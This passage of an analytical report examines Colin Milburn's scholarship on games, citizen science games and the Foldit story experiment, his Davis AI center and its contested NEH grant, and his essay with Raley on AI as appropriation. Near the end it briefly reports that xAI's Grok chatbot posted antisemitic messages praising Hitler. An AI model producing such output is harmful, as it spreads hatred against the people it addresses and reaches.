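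This shows that games gave protesters a shared language that spread easily, but not that playing games made anyone protest. The most direct evidence that it did comes from Snowden, who told the journalist Glenn Greenwald that a game's protagonist is often an ordinary person who faces grave injustice and must choose whether "to flee in fear or to fight for his beliefs". Greenwald came to accept that games had shaped Snowden's sense of justice. But this is one man's explanation of his own decision, and millions of others played similar games without leaking anything.

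Some developers tried to make the link themselves. In the German game *Eddy's Run* (2013), the player helps Snowden escape from agents and drones and can pick up an Anonymous mask to hide him in a crowd of protesters. If Snowden fails, the player can choose "try again" or "take action", and the second option leads to information about real activist groups. Milburn doesn't report how many players chose it and then joined a group, though that number would be better evidence for his argument than any slogan.

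Milburn also discusses GamerGate, the 2014 harassment campaign that some gamers ran against feminist activists and women in the technology industry. He treats it as a case of gaming culture falling back into defending the status quo. But its participants were also gamers who organized online and acted outside the game. If gaming culture can contribute to both Operation NSA and GamerGate, it may explain how people organize and what jokes they make, but it doesn't explain which side they take.

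### The PlayStation outage and the reviews

The chapter on Sony's PlayStation Network describes a similar problem on a larger scale. In April 2011 intruders broke into the network, which connected PlayStation owners for online games. Sony shut it down on April 20 and admitted on April 26 that the intruders had compromised users' account information. Milburn collected users' reactions during the outage. Some joked, some were furious with Sony or the hackers, and one wrote, "I feel like a part of me is down". He argues convincingly that the network had become part of their lives.

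He also argues that the outage was part of a contest over who has the right to experiment with technology, though he acknowledges that for many gamers the politics "were not entirely clear, and often seemed deeply confused". Most of the posts he quotes are about missing friends and wanting to play again, and people can feel that way without wanting any say in how the system works.

The reviews of *Respawn* quoted on its publisher's page are mostly favorable, though publishers don't usually quote hostile ones. In *Science Fiction Studies*, Pawel Frelik called the book one of the most perceptive and clear analyses of its subject "in a while". Mark Silcox, in *Metascience*, praised its descriptions of what it feels like to play ambitious games. Pieter Van den Heede, in *Technology and Culture*, was the most critical of the reviewers quoted. He found the book thought-provoking but "eclectic"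 and said that it "requires further interrogation".

### Unpaid work in citizen science games

From 2007 to 2012, PlayStation owners could also contribute to scientific research by running Folding@home, a Stanford University project that used their consoles' spare computing power to simulate how proteins fold. More than 15 million of them took part. In citizen science games, the players themselves solve puzzles or sort data for researchers. In *Citizens of the future*, Milburn and Wills (2021) asked why so many of these games have science fiction stories.

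They argue that the stories both hide and reveal a problem with citizen science: volunteers do the work while others may make money from the results. In *Play to Cure: Genes in Space* (2014), the player flies through space collecting valuable dust for a company, Bifrost Industries. The dust field represents genetic data from thousands of women with breast cancer, and the player's route helps researchers find unusual patterns in it. Pilots have to buy their own ship upgrades while the company gets the long-term value of the dust. This is fairly close to what might happen if a drug company used the findings.

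*Forgotten Island* (2012) is even more direct. A bossy robot makes the heroine sort photographs of moths and pays her in a currency she can spend only on parts to repair his laboratory. She eventually discovers that she is the scientist who created the laboratory and that the robot used to be her assistant. After she throws him out, she can go on sorting the photographs if she wants.

Milburn and Wills also see hope in these stories, because players can imagine a future in which everyone shares the knowledge they help to make. Their main evidence comes from *EVE Online*, a space game known for its ruthless economy. In 2016 its developers added a task called Project Discovery, in which players identified where proteins appeared in images of human cells. The scientists had hoped for 40,000 classifications a day but got as many as 900,000, and almost eight million in the first six weeks. The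 game paid players in a special currency, but many never spent it, and the developers concluded that players' strongest motive was to help science.

Some players wrote poems about the project, and another wrote a mock news report in which biology students complain that their professors are spending the proceeds on swimming pools and exotic dancers. Milburn and Wills read these as players criticizing citizen science and hoping for something better from it. These players clearly did both, but people who write poetry about a data-sorting task are unlikely to be typical of a game with around 500,000 players. Their writing also doesn't change who owns the results. Milburn and Wills recognize the danger in such hope and discuss the critic Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", in which people are attached to a hope that stops them from getting what they want.

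### Testing a story in Foldit

Milburn and his colleagues then made their own story for Foldit, a game released in 2008. Players twist a simulated protein into shapes and score points for those the software predicts will be stable. They once helped work out the structure of a viral protein in three weeks, after it had puzzled scientists for more than ten years. But the game is hard to learn, and it had no story before theirs.

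The new version, *Foldit: First Contact*, was online from May to August 2022, according to ModLab's *Foldit* page. Milburn and Justin Siegel led the project. The writers included Katherine Buse, Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal and Wills, and Dhaliwal, Josh Aaron Miller and Seth Cooper programmed it. The team placed comic-book pages between 22 training puzzles.

In the story, animals, plants and microbes worldwide start to change because their proteins are folding strangely. A new recruit, Octavia Ripley, investigates with the help of AMINA, an artificial intelligence that represents the Foldit software. They find that the proteins contain messages from aliens. The aliens are machines whose technology is made of synthetic meat, so they have assumed that computers rule the Earth and that its living things are a communications network, which they have been using to try to call AMINA. When the aliens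 learn that these living things can think, some are horrified and threaten to reprogram them, until Octavia and AMINA persuade the aliens that humans and computers can work as partners.

The writers wanted players to notice that they were doing to proteins what the aliens were doing to life on Earth. To find out whether they did, Milburn, Buse and colleagues gave the game to 44 people in Davis in May 2021 and asked them open-ended questions about its meaning (*Join the Fold*, 2023). Half connected "first contact" with their own first encounter with the game or its proteins, and some saw that this put them in the aliens' position. Almost half saw in the game a criticism of the belief that humans are superior to everything else. All the participants reported a greater appreciation of what citizen science could do.

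These answers show that people can find the intended themes when someone asks them to look. Almost all the testers had some higher education, and no comparison group played Foldit without the story. The study can't show whether players would have had these thoughts at home or whether the thoughts lasted.

In *Wrapped in Story*, Miller, Buse and colleagues (2023) ran a stronger test. They randomly assigned 1,695 new players to Foldit with or without the story and recorded what they did over about thirteen weeks. After removing faulty records and players who never properly started, they had 547 players in the story group and 740 in the other. They expected the story to help players get further in the tutorial and spend more time in the game. The table gives the averages. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the story had no effect, so a low value suggests the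 difference is real.

| Measure | With story | Without story | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time in the game | 65.8 minutes | 57.3 minutes | 0.61 |
| Time in the tutorial | 49.3 minutes | 35.3 minutes | below 0.001 |
| Tutorial levels completed | 9.16 | 8.24 | 0.11 |
| Time on research puzzles | 8.5 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 0.99 |

Only the difference in tutorial time is convincing. Players with the story spent an average of 14 more minutes in the tutorial. Miller and colleagues attribute this largely to reading, but by their figures reading took 6.2 minutes, less than half of the difference. Players spent the rest on the tutorial puzzles, though they didn't complete significantly more of them. The average time on research puzzles more than doubled, but a few very heavy players could account for that, since about four-fifths of each group never tried those puzzles.

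Even the tutorial result needs some caution. If the two groups started at about the same size, the filtering removed far more people from the story group. Those who dropped out early may have disliked the story, which would leave a keener group. Miller and colleagues say that some players quit after reading only a little of the story.

They also claim that the story increased involvement with the "core scientific tasks", which would matter most to a biochemist. The claim rests on the players who tried Foldit's Education mode, many of them probably students doing an assignment. Among these players, those with the story averaged 53.3 minutes on research puzzles and those without it averaged 6.9. But the story also affected who tried Education mode (62 players in one group and 138 in the other), so the random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Times in the story subgroup varied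 enormously, which suggests that a handful of enthusiasts produced most of the difference.

The paper won the best paper award at the 2023 Foundations of Digital Games conference, and its design provides much better evidence than a collection of admiring comments would. It supports the modest conclusion that a free comic can keep people in a difficult tutorial for longer. The surveys that might have explained why received only 22 and five responses. The experiment did not measure whether players understood more biochemistry, thought harder about ethics or produced more useful proteins, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that time and levels are only proxies for what designers of these games care about.

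## What has he said and done about artificial intelligence?

In his work on citizen science games, Milburn asked who profits when volunteers do research without pay, and he asks a similar question about generative AI. In their December 2025 essay *Inappropriate AI*, Milburn and Raley argue that companies build these systems out of other people's work, and that universities, which did much of that work, then pay to use them. He also directs CAIEF, the AI center at Davis, whose researchers study how the public could have more say over AI.

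### The center's aims

In August 2024, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds research in subjects such as history and literature, announced a grant to the center. The grant was for $499,717, according to the NEH (2024), which also funded AI centers at Bard College, North Carolina State, Oklahoma and Richmond at the same time. UC Davis said the money would support three years of research. It promised six collaborative projects, three public workshops, a conference and an online handbook on civil rights and the democratization of AI.

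The university planned to launch the center in October 2024 and added matching funds to last through the start-up period and two more years. The STS department hosts the center, which involves 26 faculty members from letters and science, engineering, and law, according to UC Davis' *Center for Artificial Intelligence and Experimental Futures*. With that many people involved, the center's published aims are not necessarily Milburn's own.

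CAIEF's *Research Overview* describes the democratization of AI as both the center's main research question and its practical goal. The term covers wider access to AI tools, closer oversight of them, and public understanding of how the models work. It also covers individuals' control over how AI systems use their data, and the public's role in designing, assessing and governing the systems.

These aims can conflict. The center warns that wider access could bring a flood of disinformation and deepfakes (realistic but fabricated media), violations of privacy and security, discrimination by algorithms, and new forms of high-tech warfare. It is hard to give everyone a tool that makes convincing forgeries and also keep a close watch on how they use it. In its statement, the center raises this problem but doesn't say which aim should take priority.

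The center has two methods. One is to study the stories people tell about AI, many of them from science fiction, and ask why some futures become imaginable and others don't. It describes a "powerful feedback loop" in which ideas about the future affect decisions now, and those decisions affect what happens next. Milburn had made a similar argument about nanotechnology. The other method is to run workshops in which people affected by AI try out democratic ways of governing it. The center divides its work into three areas, called Cultural Imaginaries, Languages and Literacies, and Civic Infrastructures.

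The center also wants to get past the choice between "utopia and apocalypse" in imagining AI. This makes sense for much of policy, since deepfakes and discrimination need attention whether or not either extreme comes true. But an apocalypse can be a forecast as well as a story, and studying the story doesn't settle whether the forecast is right, as with Drexler's assemblers. Even if a workshop chose a moderate future, the technology could still produce a terrible one.

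Neither the research statement nor "Inappropriate AI" discusses AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or whether people could lose control of advanced systems. Milburn's position on both is therefore unclear, although he has written at length about gray goo, an older story about machines out of control.

### What the center has done

CAIEF lists a November 2024 talk on relationships between humans and AI in Louisa Hall's novel *Speak*, and a lecture and workshop that December by Holden Karau on using AI to fight health insurance denials. A conference on computational social science followed in February 2025. Later speakers discussed dance, cinema, the translation of historical languages and AI versions of dead people. In April 2026 three scholars held a small symposium called "New Metaphors for AI". The fall 2026 program included Martha Kenney on resisting generative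 AI in higher education and Mona Sloane on how AI is restructuring social life.

The center's home page also lists nine recent publications. Several are about writing with AI or teaching writing, including two on courses that combine peer feedback with AI feedback. Others cover AI care companions and why language models make things up. Milburn co-wrote two of the nine, "Inappropriate AI" and a paper with Gina Bloom and others on modeling how conflicts de-escalate in Shakespeare.

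This is a solid record of talks and articles, but it includes less evidence of the experiments in democratic governance. Judging by their titles, the listed workshops were mostly about how AI works or how to use it. The closest thing to those experiments is an October 2025 talk by Nicholas Pilarski on four experiments in participatory governance, but these came from another group, the Resilient Visions CoLab. The promised handbook isn't among the nine publications. The center may still produce it, since the grant was due to run until January 2028. The government's attempt to cancel the grant would also be a good reason for a delay.

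### What happened to the grant

The grant period began on February 1, 2025. That spring the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration had set up to cut federal spending, reviewed the NEH's grants. A spreadsheet from the agency's records, reproduced in the American Historical Association's *Exhibit 32* (2026), marks CAIEF and the other four AI centers "TERM" on its list of grants to cancel.

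The Oklahoma center lost its funding on April 2, 2025, according to the student newspaper OU Daily. Davis probably lost its funding at about the same time, though HigherGov's *RAI30151225*, an entry in a grants database, dates DOGE's report of the termination to July. The entry also lists the grant as "Ongoing", but this is weak evidence that the money survived, because the entry gives its last-modified date as February 28, 2025, before the cancellations. It lists the federal commitment as $437,833, about $62,000 less than the NEH had announced, and doesn't explain the difference.

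DOGE used AI to help choose which grants to cut. Justin Fox, a member of its team, gave ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 NEH grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The answers had to be shorter than 120 characters. These details come from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), which was suing over the cancellations and called the process flawed. It is unclear whether ChatGPT was used to assess CAIEF or what the result was.

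It is also unclear why the agency canceled this grant. It evidently did not object to humanities research on AI itself, because in the summer of 2025 the NEH (2025) awarded Georgetown University $500,000, plus $250,000 in matching money, under the same program. The people reviewing CAIEF's grant may have seen its promised handbook on civil rights as DEI. The agency may also have canceled the grant because the program began as a response to an executive order by President Biden. The court exhibits include a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants".

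The reason matters because UC researchers sued, and in June 2025 a federal judge ordered the NEH and two other agencies to restore UC grants that they had ended by form letter or because of the president's orders against DEI. The form-letter part of the *Preliminary Injunction*, issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, covered any UC researcher named as project leader in the grant application. Milburn would have qualified if the NEH had sent Davis the kind of letter it sent to Berkeley.

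In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit paused the order for form-letter cancellations, according to Bloomberg Government's *9th Cir. Narrows Injunction Over UC Grants* (2025). In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the court reversed that part of the order because those researchers were essentially suing over a contract and had probably gone to the wrong court. It upheld the order for the DEI cancellations, which likely violated the First Amendment by punishing a viewpoint. The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal on November 16, 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). CAIEF's right to the money in this lawsuit therefore depends on whether the NEH canceled it over DEI.

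A New York ruling looks better for the center. On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon held that the mass termination of more than 1,400 NEH grants was unlawful and "without legal effect", according to the American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs. She also permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reported. CAIEF is on the cancellation list, which suggests that the ruling covers it.

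It is unclear whether the NEH resumed payments. The center still credited the award on its website in late October 2026, but researchers often go on acknowledging a grant after the money stops. The payments may have resumed in the summer of 2025, stopped again in December and restarted after the New York ruling. The university's matching funds may have kept the center going in the meantime.

### "Inappropriate AI"

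The essay grew out of a May 2024 conference at the University of California Humanities Research Institute (UCHRI) in Irvine. According to the program, UCHRI's *The AI Paradigm* (2024), Milburn's talk was called "Love Is Real: What Chuck Tingle Can Teach Us About Generative AI". Tingle is the pseudonym of a writer known for absurd erotic stories and, more recently, horror novels. Raley, who teaches English at UC Santa Barbara, spoke on "AI and the University as a Service", which is much closer to the essay's subject. She had also published on that subject with Matthew Kirschenbaum in 2024, so the essay's interest in university contracts may owe more to her than to Milburn.

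Milburn and Raley begin with the word "appropriate", which comes from a Latin verb meaning "make one's own". The University of California put "appropriateness" first in its 2021 principles for AI, and in 2023 Michigan, Massachusetts and Caltech used the word in their guidance. Milburn and Raley argue that it lets administrators sound ethical and in control while they bring in a technology whose effects they haven't properly considered. This is a fair complaint about vague policies, but they quote the adjective far more than the rules around it, so it is hard to tell how vague these policies are.

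They then use the word to criticize the technology, calling generative AI systems "appropriation machines" because developers can't train or improve them without text, images and data from elsewhere. They don't say that this is always illegal, since some of the material belongs to nobody and the law may permit other uses. They also accept that the output can be "genuinely novel and creative".

Much of the training material is academic. Meta trained its language models on millions of books and articles from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library that consists mostly of academic publications. Milburn and Raley argue that fiction and journalism give a model its style and range, but that it needs published research to get facts right. Universities also did much of the basic research behind the models, largely with public money, and train the people who build them, then buy licenses to use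 them. Milburn and Raley compare this with academic publishing, in which universities give articles to commercial publishers for free and pay heavily to read them.

The comparison is good, but it leaves out that a license also pays for computers, engineering and support, which a subscription to an old journal article mostly doesn't. Universities often don't own the copyright in their professors' books and articles, so it isn't obvious that AI companies owe them the money. LibGen's contents show that Meta took a great deal of academic writing, but not how much a model's accuracy depends on it.

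### The court cases

US law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", especially when the copier makes something new from the original. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training an AI model on books was highly transformative and appeared to be fair use if the company had acquired the books legally. Anthropic had downloaded many of them from pirate libraries. In September it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, the largest copyright settlement on record, without admitting wrongdoing.

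Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* the same month, but for a narrower reason. The fiction writers who sued hadn't given enough evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He added that training AI on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and he advised companies to pay. Both rulings came from trial judges and don't bind other courts.

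Milburn and Raley report both cases accurately. Neither case refutes their argument, because a court can find appropriation legal without making it fair in the ordinary sense. But the cases don't support the argument much. The Anthropic settlement was about how the company got the books, and a company that bought every book would avoid that problem and still have what Milburn and Raley call an appropriation machine.

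Milburn and Raley are less careful in their account of the politics. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material. Two months later, the administration fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, after a report from her office recommended licensing for training data. They link the firing to the report and describe it as in line with OpenAI's lobbying. The timing makes the link to the report plausible, but they give no other evidence for it.

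A bigger problem is that people appropriate too. Milburn and Raley quote the French theorist Michel de Certeau, who wrote that everyday life works by "poaching" on other people's property, and they note that the courts' reasoning is very similar. Milburn had also written warmly about gamers and hackers who take a company's product and turn it into something else. If this is good when a modder does it, the objection to AI companies has to be about something else, such as their size, profits or refusal to pay. Those are reasonable objections, but they are more about money and power than appropriation.

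### Who decides what is appropriate?

Milburn and Raley also accuse AI companies of revising their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave, so that users decide which contexts are appropriate for its use. In their view, users now do regulatory work that developers "no longer even pretend to perform".

This is too strong, at least for OpenAI. In October 2026 the company published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which tells its models to serve what people value and ordinarily to treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of that. The models must do so under human oversight and within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Users do get a lot of discretion, as Milburn and Raley say, but the company still claims the right to set limits, which its models may or may not keep to.

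Their main example is from July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages praising Hitler. xAI removed what it called "inappropriate posts" and attributed the episode to training data it had recently prioritized. Milburn and Raley are right that this diverted attention from the engineers who had chosen the data, but xAI was blaming its data rather than handing responsibility to its users.

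### Licenses and the alternative

The essay's main example of a university as customer is California State University (CSU). In February 2025 CSU announced a package of licenses that would give AI tools to every student and employee and make CSU the first "AI-empowered university system". Its chancellor, Mildred García, said the plan would improve education in all fields, help faculty with teaching and research, and prepare the workforce that California's economy would need. She also called the adoption "equitable".

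Milburn and Raley dismiss most of this as marketing, and García indeed offers no evidence in the statement for the promised benefits. But they don't answer the best argument for the deal, which is that without it, students who can afford good AI tools will have them and other students won't. CAIEF itself lists wider access to AI among its concerns. A university could meet that concern without a commercial license, perhaps by running a model that its developer has released for anyone to use, but Milburn and Raley don't discuss this option in the essay.

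They argue that even if universities charged AI companies for their research, the universities would still be treating knowledge as a commodity and would still end up as the companies' customers. They say universities should instead accept that AI is "inappropriate", meaning that it has nothing of its own apart from what it has taken in, and then take that material back or put it to other uses. They call for "new models of reciprocity" and for collective ownership of what they term the value chain of knowledge production.

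Milburn and Raley propose very little policy. They don't say whether CSU should cancel its licenses, who would belong to the collective, how it would pay for computing, or what professors should tell their classes now. They admit that the change would require "psychosocial retraining and a new institutional consensus", and that calling this challenging is an understatement. They still say that the long-term benefits would be "incalculable", but their plan has no details from which to estimate them.

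Their reason for rejecting better contracts is also weak. A contract that paid scholars, named its sources and let universities inspect the training data would still be a commercial deal, but it would address several of their complaints. They could support it as a first step and still want collective ownership later.

Jaimey Fisher's *Introduction*, which opens the series of conference essays, is friendlier. Fisher agrees that it is a "costly irony" for universities to license technologies that have extracted so much of their own work, but he points out that none of the contributors rejects AI out of hand. That fits Milburn's position, since researchers at his center use AI in writing courses and to make images for its website.
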